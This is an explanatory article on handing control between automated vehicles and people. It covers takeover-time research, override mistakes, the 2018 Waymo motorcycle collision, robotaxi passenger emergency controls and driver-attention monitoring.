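Suppose a car is doing 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph) towards a stationary vehicle, on a dry road where full braking slows it by 7.5 metres per second every second. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

30² / (2 × 7.5) = 60 metres

The car covers 30 metres for every second before the driver brakes, in addition to the 60 metres it covers while braking. A 1.5-second takeover adds 45 metres, for a total of 105, and a 4-second takeover adds 120 metres, for a total of 180. At 30 metres per second, the time budgets are 3.5 and 6 seconds, so the driver needs two seconds more than the takeover time.

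A small delay matters a great deal. In the table, the obstacle comes into view at 105 metres, which is just far enough ahead for the driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond.

| Takeover time | Distance covered before braking | Total distance needed | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 45 metres | 105 metres | Stops just short |
| 2 seconds | 60 metres | 120 metres | 54 km/h |
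| 2.5 seconds | 75 metres | 135 metres | 76 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 90 metres | 150 metres | 94 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 120 metres | 180 metres | 108 km/h |

A driver who is half a second late still hits the obstacle at half the original speed, because a braking car loses half its speed in the last quarter of its braking distance.

On a wet road where the car can slow at only 4 metres per second squared, the braking distance grows to about 112 metres. Swerving does not save much room at this speed. Moving three metres sideways, with a firm sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, takes about 1.7 seconds and 52 metres of road, and it works only if the next lane is empty. The calculation also assumes that the driver brakes fully at once, and many people do not.

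### How long people take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of measurements, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies gave 520 average times for different groups and conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 2.72 seconds travels about 82 metres before taking over.

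The very long times may show that drivers had plenty of time, rather than that they were struggling. The study with the 19.79-second average gave them a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. More generally, people took 1.35 seconds longer when they had a larger time budget. The overall average therefore reflects both how fast people can take over and how fast they think they need to.

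Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which is better evidence of cause than comparing one experiment with another.

| Difference between the conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 seconds longer |
| Looking at a screen or text without holding it | 0.29 seconds longer |
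| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| A sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request* | 1.41 seconds shorter |

*Five or fewer studies.

At motorway speed, a driver holding a phone travels about 40 metres further before taking over. The effect of practice also means that experimental results may not apply to owners, who may go months without an urgent takeover, whereas many participants take over several times in an hour.

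Reviewers disagree about how traffic affects takeover time. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that takeover times fell by 10.8 percent with each step towards heavier traffic. *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed 83 articles, found that they rose, as did Zhang and colleagues. Both effects could be real, because heavy traffic may make drivers watch more closely but also gives them more to check before they move.

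These averages don't show how slow the slowest drivers are. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the means and that collisions are outliers. The 1.45-second standard deviation describes the spread between groups, not between individual drivers. The times also have a long tail of slow responses, so a time budget equal to the average might be too short for roughly four drivers in ten.

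Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) notes that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. It cites records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, which averaged 1.14 seconds overall. A designer can't safely plan for either average without knowing who was driving and what had happened.

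### Why the first touch is not yet control

In many experiments, the takeover time ends when the driver turns the wheel by two degrees or presses the brake pedal by a tenth of its travel. Neither action changes the car's motion much, and the driver may still be working out what is happening.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of Level 2 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They excluded turns, intentional lane changes and stops at lights, which left 6,206 takeovers while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6 percent of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation disengaged.

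Wang and Zhou then looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. They measured time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 percent of these takeovers, it fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch to manual driving.

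The drivers did not necessarily make things worse, because the gap was already shrinking and brakes need time to reverse that, whoever applies them. The recordings also don't show what the automation would have done if the driver had left it on. The sample may be unusual too, since all the cars were running or recording with openpilot, a driver-assistance system that enthusiasts can fit themselves. Still, the result shows that the most dangerous moment often comes after the driver has officially taken over.

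Full recovery takes longer still. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) reports two simulator experiments in which drivers needed eight to ten seconds to steady their speed and steering. Their heart rate and skin conductance took longer to settle. McDonald and colleagues cite evidence that a return to normal control may take up to 40 seconds.

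A time budget should therefore include a buffer after the driver first touches the controls. In the experiments Liang and colleagues could use for this calculation, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the researchers' recommended time budgets left another 6 seconds. Recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. A longer budget is not always better, because a driver who receives a request long before anything seems wrong may take it for a false alarm.

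### Takeover requests and silent failures

UN Regulation 157 gives a Level 3 driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request. The car keeps driving itself during this time. If the driver has not responded after ten seconds, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop. The manoeuvre may begin sooner if a serious fault occurs.

A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in ten seconds. A driver who touches the wheel after 2.7 seconds has done so with time to spare, but one who then needs another eight seconds to steady the car will take slightly more than ten seconds in total. The regulation also cannot guarantee ten seconds' warning before every hazard. If a crash happens just ahead, the car has to request a takeover when it detects the problem, and must deal with an imminent collision itself.

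When automation fails silently, for example by following the wrong line on the road, the driver gets no warning. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) reports that drivers in earlier experiments responded within about one to two seconds when the need to steer was obvious, but their steering took considerably longer to settle.

Less obvious failures take longer to notice. Mole and colleagues had people supervise a simulated car whose steering began to drift without warning on a tight bend. The drift ranged from negligible to severe, and participants pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over. The more slowly the car drifted, the later they reacted and the more their reactions varied. A mild failure gives drivers more time to react, but they use some of it noticing the problem. The researchers' model of these responses predicted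 high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. Even that prediction may be optimistic, because the steering drifted in every 15-second trial and participants had good reason to expect it.

McDonald and colleagues compared failures with and without an alert. In a simulator, 64 drivers followed another vehicle at 65 mph with a one-second gap. The vehicle ahead either braked or changed lanes, revealing a stalled car five or ten seconds away. When this happened, some drivers received a sound and a visual request, and the others received nothing.

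The alert made no statistically significant difference to how soon drivers took over or how close they came to a collision, although the median takeover was slower without an alert in every scenario. The test was poorly suited to detecting a benefit, which may explain why the result seems to contradict the 0.58-second benefit found by Zhang and colleagues. The researchers had told all drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and concentrate on the drive, so there was little inattention for an alert to correct. They also excluded the 11 of 256 drives that ended in a crash, where an alert might have mattered most.

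An alert is therefore probably worth having, particularly for drivers who are looking elsewhere, but it doesn't help with failures that the automation can't detect.

### Overrides that go wrong

A driver who takes over late has less room and must steer or brake harder. But in the review of 51 studies, shorter takeover times also went with harsher acceleration and braking, more weaving within the lane and a moderate increase in crash rates. Haste may cause some of this, but urgent situations would produce both fast reactions and crashes even if haste did no harm.

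Drivers can easily steer too much at speed. For the same turn of the wheel, sideways acceleration grows roughly with the square of the speed, so a movement that feels mild at 50 km/h produces about four times the sideways acceleration at 100 km/h. In Paula and colleagues' experiment, the drivers who drifted into the oncoming lane turned the wheel by about 90 degrees on average to get back, and all but one did not brake while doing so. Distraction may make drivers oversteer more. Mole and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers with an extra mental task turned the wheel about 15 percent further after a silent failure.

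Drivers may also use the wrong pedal. Paula and colleagues gave the same 32 people a second surprise, in which the car mistook a turning vehicle for an obstacle and braked hard with a truck following behind. Pressing the accelerator would have cancelled the braking, but only seven people did so before the car stopped. Another seven pressed the brake, nine put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it, and nine did not move their foot. Half of the participants had read instructions, based on real owners' manuals, that explained how to override the system, and they did no better than the others.

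The seven who succeeded took 0.82 seconds on average to move their foot and another 1.09 seconds to press the pedal. Moving from the accelerator to the brake usually takes 0.15 to 0.3 seconds. Drivers have practised that movement for years, whereas accelerating in response to a collision warning goes against what they have learned.

Pressing the accelerator to override emergency braking may also be a bad idea, because the car may have detected something the driver missed. If it has, accelerating could cause the crash that the braking is meant to prevent. The threshold for this override should be much higher than for braking, and some of the people who hesitated may have judged the situation sensibly. Carmakers can't rely on drivers to correct false emergency braking, so they have to prevent most of it in the software.

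Drivers can also override the automation by accident, for example by catching the wheel with a knee or sleeve, or by pressing a pedal while reaching for something. UN Regulation 157 therefore requires the force needed to override the steering to be high enough to prevent this. But a higher threshold also means that drivers must apply more force in an emergency, when they may have only one hand on the wheel.

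An accidental override is most dangerous when the driver thinks the automation is still on. Suppose a driver touches the brake in a gentle bend with a radius of one kilometre, without realizing that this also switches off the steering assistance. If the car then runs straight on at 30 metres per second, it starts to leave a typical motorway lane after about 1.4 seconds, which is roughly how long the simulator drivers took to steer when they could see an oncoming vehicle.

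Differences between cars make this mistake more likely. The simulated car in Paula and colleagues' study went into standby when the driver steered or pressed a pedal, as some Volkswagens do, and resumed by itself once the driver had finished and the car was back in the middle of its lane. In McDonald and colleagues' simulator, pressing the brake turned the automation off. A driver used to the first system might let go of the wheel in the second and expect the car to steer.

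### The 2018 Waymo collision

In October 2018, a safety driver for Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, took over from the automation and hit a motorcyclist. It happened on El Camino Real in Mountain View, the road where the Google car had hit the bus in 2016.

According to Waymo's (2018) collision report to the California regulator, a Waymo car was driving itself at about 21 mph in the middle of three lanes. A truck was blocking two lanes, and a car on the left began to move into the middle lane to avoid it. The safety driver took manual control "out of an abundance of caution" and began to move into the right-hand lane. A motorcycle travelling at about 28 mph behind the Waymo car had just entered that lane to overtake. The two vehicles collided at the Waymo car's right rear corner, and the motorcyclist was injured.

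The driver noticed the hazard, decided quickly and reached the controls in time, but chose the wrong action. The motorcycle was only about 7 mph faster than the car, but it had just changed lanes, so a glance in the mirror a few seconds earlier might have shown an empty right-hand lane. Braking in the middle lane would have kept the car out of anybody's path. At 21 mph, the car could have stopped in about six metres once the brakes were fully on. Braking would also have carried some risk, because the motorcycle behind was faster.

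In *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said that before the collision the software had been tracking everything around the car and had correctly predicted what the other driver and the motorcyclist would do. In a simulation, it avoided a collision by slowing down and moving slightly within its lane. If that is right, the override that injured someone was unnecessary.

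The claim is plausible, since a car that stays in the middle lane can't hit a motorcycle in the right-hand one. But, as TechHQ's *Human crashes robot-driven car* objected, Waymo released no empirical data about the incident, so outsiders could not check the result. A simulation also has to assume how other people would have responded if the car had behaved differently. The motorcyclist might not have changed lanes in the same way if the car in front had slowed, and the merging driver might have sped up or braked.

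A single simulation cannot show whether overrides do more good than harm. Waymo runs a simulation after every takeover, according to The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), which was sceptical of the company's claim. A count of how many takeovers prevented a simulated crash and how many led to a real one would be much better evidence than one case that Waymo chose to publicize.

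### When a remote operator takes over

Two of Tesla's robotaxis crashed in Austin after remote operators took control, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reading of NHTSA's data. In July 2025, a safety monitor in one car asked for help. A remote operator took over, increased the speed and drove up a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator drove into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Each car had a monitor behind the wheel and no passengers.

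The operators were apparently trying to get a car past an obstacle or out of an awkward spot when they hit large stationary objects, and nothing in these brief accounts suggests an emergency. They had to judge distances from camera images without feeling how the car moved, and any delay in the connection would have made this harder. At 9 mph, a car travels about 1.2 metres in 0.3 seconds, so even a short delay matters near a barricade.

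The two crashes show that low speed is not enough protection. They don't establish how dangerous remote driving is, because the reports omit how often operators took over without an accident. Engadget points out that remote staff at other robotaxi services usually advise the software and leave the driving to it, so the car's own sensors still check the path.

### Should cars restrict human overrides?

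Some people took the Waymo collision as an argument for removing the human. After describing the company's simulation, Digital Trends concluded that Waymo would do well to get cars without safety drivers onto the streets sooner. A less drastic option would keep the supervisor but let the car reject some overrides.

The case for restriction gets stronger as the automation improves. Suppose that a supervisor prevents 70 percent of the crashes the car would otherwise have, but needlessly overrides it in 5 percent of the conflicts it would have handled, and that 1 in 1,000 of those needless overrides causes a crash. These numbers are invented, but the 5 percent rate is low compared with the JARI simulator study, where researchers stepped in on about a fifth of the overtakings that the car could have completed.

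| Crashes per 100,000 conflicts without a supervisor | Prevented by overrides | Caused by overrides | Net effect of the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 5 | 65 fewer |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 fewer |
| 1 | 0.7 | 5 | 4.3 more |

With these figures, overrides do more harm than good when the automation fails in fewer than about 1 in 14,000 conflicts. If supervisors become less attentive as failures become rarer, they will rescue a smaller share of those failures, and overrides will start to do more harm than good at a higher failure rate.

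Nobody knows where a given car falls in this table, because the last two columns depend on how often overrides prevent and cause crashes, and companies publish little about either. The averages also hide the situations in which the automation is weakest. A car that almost never fails on a familiar road may fail far more often at roadworks, where a supervisor could still be very useful.

A more basic objection is that the car would have to decide which overrides to refuse using the same sensors and software that may be wrong. In Tempe, Uber's software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact. If it had been allowed to reject overrides it classified as unnecessary, it could have rejected one made before then. In a silent failure, the automation has by definition not detected its error, so a general power to refuse could block the supervisor when intervention was most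 needed. It would also be unreasonable to make a Level 2 driver responsible for the car and then stop them from controlling it.

These objections are much weaker against a narrow restriction. UN Regulation 157 allows a Level 3 car to reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. The car then only has to judge whether there is something in the space the driver is steering towards, not whether the driver was right to step in. In the 2018 collision, this limited form of shared steering could have resisted the move into the motorcycle's lane and left the driver free to brake.

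A car that resists steering could block a swerve the driver needed if its sensors falsely detected a vehicle. It should therefore leave the brake fully available. Braking can cause a rear-end collision, but it keeps the car out of other lanes and gives a driver who has misread the situation more time to notice the mistake.

Remote operators, by contrast, seldom need to act within seconds. A company can have them suggest a route and program the car not to follow it if something is in the way. When the car is wrong, it usually stays stuck until somebody reaches it.

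## Intervening from a passenger seat

Anyone in a car can notice that it is about to do something dangerous, but only the person in the driver's seat can reach the pedals. Passengers can warn the driver, press a button that tells the software to stop, or call the company that runs the car, but all of these usually take longer than braking.

How much a passenger can do depends on why they are in the car. A friend sitting beside a Level 2 driver, a company monitor in the front passenger seat and a robotaxi rider have different views, controls and expectations.

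| Person | What they can see | What they can do | Whom they expect to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger beside a Level 2 driver | The road ahead and the driver, but little in the mirrors | Speak, or reach for the wheel | The driver |
| Company monitor in the front passenger seat | The road ahead and the car's screen, but little in the mirrors | Press commands on the screen, call for remote help, reach for the wheel if there is one | The car, until it errs |
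| Robotaxi rider | Often only part of the road, and a passenger screen | Ask the car to pull over, call support | The car, the monitor if there is one, or the company |

### Beside a human driver

The best way for a passenger to intervene is to speak to the driver. If a warning takes one second to say and the driver then needs 1.5 seconds to take over, a car on the motorway travels about 75 metres before the driver has control. A short instruction such as "brake" is probably better than "look out", which leaves the driver to search for the hazard.

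Passengers may also keep quiet because they assume the driver has seen the problem, and the driver may take their silence to mean that all is well. If the driver is relying on the car and the passenger is relying on the driver, both can watch a hazard approach without doing anything.

It is usually a bad idea for a passenger to grab the wheel. In many cars this switches off the automated steering, and the passenger still can't reach the brake pedal. The driver may also be pulling the other way. If the driver has collapsed, a safer option in many cars is to hold the electronic parking brake switch, which slows a moving car to a stop and is often within the passenger's reach.

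Some companies discourage passengers from talking to the safety driver. MOIA, Volkswagen's ride-sharing company, asks riders in its test vehicles to talk to the driver as little as possible and to avoid loud conversation (*In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center*). The rule is sensible because chatting distracts the driver, but a rider who has read it may hesitate to point out a cyclist the driver has missed. MOIA could make an explicit exception for hazards without encouraging chatting.

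### Tesla's monitors and the Cybercab

When Tesla opened its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat of each Model Y. Riders' videos showed commands on the central screen for pulling over and for stopping in the lane. The employees often kept a hand near the button that opens the door. Many viewers suspected that this button also stopped the car, but they could not confirm it from the videos.

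A monitor in the passenger seat can reach the steering wheel but not the pedals. They can tell the software to stop, but they can't press the brake or accelerate out of another vehicle's way. This makes them a weaker safeguard than a safety driver, especially if the software has failed. However, having fewer controls makes the decision simpler. A Waymo safety driver hit a motorcyclist in 2018 by steering into another lane, and a monitor who can only stop the car is less likely to make that mistake.

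A monitor also changes what riders expect, because someone in the back seat can reasonably rely on an employee in the front to watch the road and the car. When the company removes that employee, the rider gets no controls or training to compensate.

The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It began carrying the public in limited areas of Austin on 3 September 2026. *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that NHTSA was looking into the rollout the next day. The agency's questions concern the vehicle more than its software, because federal standards generally require the missing equipment. Tesla had announced no exemption and appeared to be relying on self-certification, under which American carmakers declare that their vehicles comply and the regulator checks afterwards. The Department of Transportation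 has separately proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles.

Whether someone without pedals can stop the car depends on how the company has wired the stop control. If the button sends a request to the driving software, it won't work when that software has frozen. A button connected to a separate brake controller could still work, but the car would stop without checking what was behind it.

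### What a robotaxi rider can do

According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a safety plan filed with California's public utilities regulator, riders can press "Pull over" on the screen in the car or in the app. The car confirms the request with a sound and a message, then looks for a safe place to stop, taking into account parking laws, free kerb space and nearby road users. The rider can cancel the request. The plan describes no button that makes the car stop immediately in its lane.

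Anyone in the car, including people without a Waymo account, can also call a support agent from the screen. The agent can see live information about the trip. Waymo says its staff typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds. In some situations the screen also shows riders options to report an urgent need for help or to sound the horn.

None of these controls lets the rider drive. Waymo bars riders from the driver's seat and tells them not to touch the steering wheel, pedals or gear shifter. It says it monitors "important controls". If a ride stops unexpectedly, Waymo tells riders to keep their seat belts on and leave the controls alone while they wait for support.

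It is less clear what the car does if someone grabs the wheel anyway. InsideEVs' *‘Resisting The Urge’* reports that Waymo cars are designed to stop safely and alert support if they detect interference with their controls. Axios (2026) warns riders only that someone from support will come on the line. Waymo's safety plan says the car will stop automatically if someone tampers with its exterior sensors, but it does not say the same about the steering wheel. Riders should therefore not rely on grabbing the wheel to stop the car.

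MOIA's test vehicles have two buttons above each seat, one for support and a red one marked "SOS/Stop". MOIA's instructions say that the red button immediately connects the rider to the control centre. They do not say that it stops the vehicle, although many people would expect this from the label.

### Emergency stops and emergency calls

Industry guidance distinguishes an emergency stop, which halts the vehicle, from an emergency call, which connects the rider to staff who find out what is wrong and decide what the vehicle should do. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Passenger-Initiated Emergency Trip Interruption* (2020) recommends that every company-run vehicle at Levels 4 and 5 have at least one of these functions. It acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to balance riders' control against the risk of unexpected results in moving traffic.

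A year earlier, another industry group, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, had gone further. Its *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019) recommended a stop control that every paying passenger could use at any time. Its examples of emergencies were a fire in the cabin, violence between passengers, a bridge collapse and an earthquake. The car might not detect most of these events, or might not recognize them as reasons to stop. The group did not list bad driving, so a control built to its guidance may not suit a rider who wants to correct the car's driving.

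Under this guidance, a car that receives an emergency request first looks for an immediately available place to stop outside moving traffic. If there isn't one, it makes a controlled stop in its lane. It may then switch on its hazard lights, warn the passengers about passing vehicles and wait until the company authorizes it to move.

Stopping in the lane can be more dangerous than whatever alarmed the rider. On a motorway, the stopped robotaxi becomes an obstacle like the stationary Honda in the San Antonio crash. Waymo's plan covers motorways as well as city streets. Its remote staff can move a stranded car from a motorway lane to the shoulder, but only over a very short distance and at very low speed.

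To discourage misuse, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium suggests warning labels, careful placement of the control, and a design that requires two movements, such as lifting a cover and then pressing. These measures also slow down someone who has a good reason to stop the vehicle. The delay from a second movement is serious when another vehicle is two seconds away, though it hardly matters if the cabin is filling with smoke on a quiet street.

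### Two seconds before a van arrives

Suppose a robotaxi starts to pull out from the kerb, accelerating gently at 1.5 metres per second squared. A van approaching at 30 mph is two seconds, or about 27 metres, away. The front of the robotaxi is 1.5 metres from the van's path. A rider sees the van just as the car starts to move.

Suppose the robotaxi's stop button starts the brakes 0.2 seconds after the rider presses it, and the car then slows at 5 metres per second squared. If neither the car's software nor the van driver reacts, the result depends on when the rider presses the button.

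| Rider presses the button after | Front of the robotaxi when the van arrives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1.0 metre short of the van's path |
| 1.0 second | 0.1 metres short |
| 1.5 seconds | 1.2 metres inside the van's path |
| Never | 1.5 metres inside |

The rider has about one second to decide that the car is wrong, find the button and press it. In the simulator experiment by Paula and colleagues, drivers facing an oncoming vehicle took 0.8 seconds just to move their hands and start steering, even though they already knew where the wheel was. A rider could probably respond within a second only with a finger already on the button, and even that might be too slow if pressing it takes two movements.

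Pressing the button after 1.5 seconds barely changes where the robotaxi is when the van arrives, but it may still reduce the robotaxi's speed and would keep it from driving on after a collision. The van driver has a better chance of preventing the crash. If they react within a second and brake hard, they can stop in about 25 metres, just short of the robotaxi.

Other controls are too slow to help. A pull-over request makes the car look for a parking place, and the car might complete the manoeuvre the passenger wants to stop before it finds one. A support agent may take up to 60 seconds to answer, which could be nearly a minute too late.

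The rider may also have misjudged the situation. If the van is four seconds away, the robotaxi may have plenty of time to join the lane and get up to speed. Pressing the button at 1.5 seconds would then create the danger the rider feared, by stopping the robotaxi with its front in the van's path.

### When passengers press the button

Experiments suggest that people often press a button when nothing dangerous is happening. In *When Three Share the Ride*, 36 people aged 18 to 30, none of whom had been a passenger in an automated vehicle, sat in a virtual car in groups of three. Each group took four ten-minute drives, two with a participant at the wheel and two with the automation driving. One drive of each kind was routine, and the other included a roadblock and an overturned car. Participants held down a trigger whenever they lost trust, but the trigger had no effect on the car.

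| Drive | Average trust afterwards (1 to 7) | Average time holding the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, routine | 3.71 | 33 seconds |
| Automated, with hazards | 4.10 | 15 seconds |
| Human driver, routine | 4.54 | 9 seconds |
| Human driver, with hazards | 4.67 | 7 seconds |

The participants held the trigger longest on the routine automated drive. If the trigger had stopped the car, many of the stops would have been where there was no obstacle. Some participants complained that the car gave no turn signals, stopped without explanation or seemed to go round in circles. These are fair reasons to lose trust in a car, but not all of them would justify stopping it in traffic.

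The researchers did not record the car's movements, so they could not match each press to what the car was doing. The roads had no other traffic, which made the drives feel unreal to some groups and removed the main danger of a sudden stop. The human drivers couldn't use the trigger while they drove, so the comparison probably somewhat overstates trust in them.

People who held the trigger for longer also tended to report less trust, with a moderate correlation of −0.41 that leaves most of the variation unexplained. According to the paper, this analysis used only the automated drives, but the reported sample size matches the number of questionnaires from all four drives. Part of the correlation may therefore come from the difference between human and automated driving.

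The conversations help explain why a press is hard to interpret. Participants sometimes discussed whether to press, and those in the front seat seemed particularly engaged in watching the road. Others did not press because they had given up on the car, so a company could not assume that riders who didn't press were content. In a real robotaxi, a group might also still be discussing whether to press when the one second in which it would help has passed.

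### Does a control that raises trust also improve safety?

In *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Avgousti (2025) gave passengers buttons that affected the car. Thirty-six people each took three virtual rides. The first had no buttons or explanations, the second had only buttons, and the third had both. On the third ride, half of the participants heard explanations such as "The car is stopping. Obstacle ahead" and the other half read them.

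An "Inform" button made the car more cautious for seven seconds, or moved it forward slowly if it had stopped. An "Intervene" button stopped a moving car, but if the car was stopping for an obstacle, the button made it ignore the obstacle and drive on.

On the final ride, each participant pressed the buttons about seven times in ten minutes. The ride included five events in which the car slowed or stopped for an obstacle, and the car was programmed to handle all of them. Most of the presses were therefore probably not needed to prevent a crash. Some participants pressed for other reasons, such as wanting the car to brake earlier and more gently.

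The 17 people who spoke positively about the buttons gave the car an average trust score of 5.03 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for the rest, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). They also pressed the buttons less often (6.2 times compared with 8.5), but chance could easily explain that difference. Spoken explanations had no clear advantage over written ones in either trust or number of presses.

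Participants rated their trust only for a ride with buttons, so the scores cannot show whether the buttons raised trust. People who like automation may also like its buttons. Participants who were more comfortable with automation beforehand did trust the car more, and they pressed the buttons less. The rankings are somewhat better evidence that people value control together with explanations, since 32 of the 36 found the ride with both the least uncomfortable. But it was also everyone's last ride, so they had had time to get used to the car. Twelve people preferred the ride with neither buttons nor explanations to the one with buttons alone.

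None of this shows that such buttons make a ride safer. One participant said having the option to intervene gave them peace of mind, even though they hardly used it. A button that did nothing could give the same peace of mind until someone needed it and found that it didn't work.

How often riders are right matters as much as how quickly they act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robotaxi makes a dangerous move once in 100,000 manoeuvres, and that riders notice nine in ten of these but are also alarmed by one safe manoeuvre in 1,000. There would be about 110 false alarms for every real danger they notice, so an alarmed rider would be right less than 1 percent of the time. The share of false alarms will grow as the car's driving improves, unless riders also become less easily alarmed.

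Stopping at the kerb would be borderline here under the 1 percent threshold from the earlier obstacle example. A needless override does more harm in a live lane, so stopping there would be a mistake.

A control could still improve safety indirectly. A rider who can ask the car to pull over has less reason to grab the wheel or open a door in moving traffic, and may be more willing to use a service that drives well. Both effects seem plausible, though there isn't much evidence for either yet.

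### Emergencies that a stop button does not solve

Many emergencies have nothing to do with how the car drives. The UK Department for Transport's *User requirements to enable passengers of automated passenger services* (2025) studied 91 people, including ten children, in a virtual self-driving taxi. The participants had a wide range of disabilities, ages and backgrounds. Each experienced three of six emergencies, in scenes lasting 10 to 15 seconds, and explained what they would do and what help they would need.

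In four of the six scenes, the taxi had already stopped or stopped by itself. A stranger tried to open the door at a red light, another vehicle hit the taxi from behind, a flood blocked the road, and a fire broke out while the doors would not open. In the other two, a fellow passenger fell ill and the taxi missed its destination. Someone locked in a burning car needs a manual door release that they can find and operate, and a stop button would do little to help them.

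Participants most often needed to know what was happening, and next most often needed a safe way out. They also wanted live operators, help in dealing with people outside the car and information about how to continue their journey. These needs varied from person to person. A blind rider cannot use a warning shown only on a screen, and a wheelchair user may need a ramp to get out.

The study is useful for finding needs that designers might overlook, but it did not measure how many people could complete each task under pressure. The participants were in no danger, and a moderator in the virtual car prompted them to reflect on their decisions. No scene required a passenger to correct a driving error in time to prevent a crash.

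Real riders report similar concerns. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had used robotaxis in China and took 22 rides themselves. Some interviewees were anxious about having less control, while others felt safer than with a human driver because the car was cautious and obeyed the law. Several of the problems they described involved emergencies, including not knowing what to do and getting too little instruction from the companies. All the interviewees were between 19 and 29 and had chosen to take a robotaxi, so the study leaves out people who avoid robotaxis because they feel powerless in them.

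### How much authority riders should have

The case for giving riders more authority is strongest when they notice something the car has not detected. A rider may smell smoke, see that a friend has stopped breathing, or realize that a coat is caught in the door. Calling support may take too long and requires a working connection. Riders did not choose the software and cannot inspect it, so it seems unreasonable to keep them in a moving car when they want to get out.

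Threats from outside the car complicate this argument. In Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, riders harassed by strangers described feeling "powerless". Waymo replied that riders can call the emergency services through the app, speak to support, change their destination or ask the car to pull over. But a rider whose car is surrounded probably wants it to leave. A button that forced the car forward could kill somebody, and a stop button would only help the people blocking it.

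The case against giving riders more authority is that companies can't count on them to be alert, sober or well informed. Some riders fall asleep so deeply that others call 911, according to the Transport Topics headline *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. A child might press a red button out of curiosity, and two riders might disagree about whether to stop. Rare mistakes also add up in a large fleet. Waymo's January 2026 filing reports more than 450,000 driverless trips a week. If one in 10,000 ended with a needless stop in a live lane, there would be more than 45 such stops every week.

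Both sides have a point, but they are mostly thinking of different controls. Riders should always be able to end the trip, call for help and open the doors once the car has stopped. For most stop requests, the car should choose where to stop, because it can check the traffic behind. Riders should also have a control that stops the car immediately in its lane for emergencies such as a fire, with a cover to prevent accidental use. They should not be able to make the car drive on when it has detected something in its way, since a mistaken request could injure people who had no say in the decision.

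Companies should also tell riders plainly what each button does and how quickly it works. A rider who thinks a pull-over button is an emergency brake may wait too long to call for help, or may press it just before a crash and expect the car to stop. Waymo already plays a safety video at the start of each rider's first trip, and that video would be a good place to explain the difference.

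## Checking the driver's attention and warning in time

A Level 2 driver has all the controls that a robotaxi passenger lacks, but may not use them in time if they are looking at a screen. Many cars therefore have a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors to estimate whether the driver is paying attention. The car warns a driver who seems distracted, and some cars slow down or stop if the warnings have no effect.

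Driver-monitoring sensors measure only outward signs of attention, such as a hand on the wheel or eyes pointing at the windscreen. Drivers can show both signs without watching the traffic. In two fatal crashes in 2024, Ford's monitoring system registered the drivers as attentive just before they hit stationary cars.

### How a car estimates attention

The older method uses a torque sensor in the steering wheel, and the car warns the driver if the sensor detects no turning force for a set time. The car may therefore warn a driver whose hand is resting lightly on the wheel, and a weight hung from the rim may prevent a warning when the driver's hands are off it. Some wheels instead have a touch-sensitive rim, which detects a resting hand but still can't detect where the driver is looking.

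Tesla's older driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on for 37 minutes of the trip that ended in the fatal Florida crash of 2016. According to the NTSB, it detected torque on the steering wheel for only 25 seconds, about 1 percent of that time. The agency later urged six carmakers to find a better way to check drivers' attention than torque alone, which they had all relied on. It rates five of their responses as acceptable.

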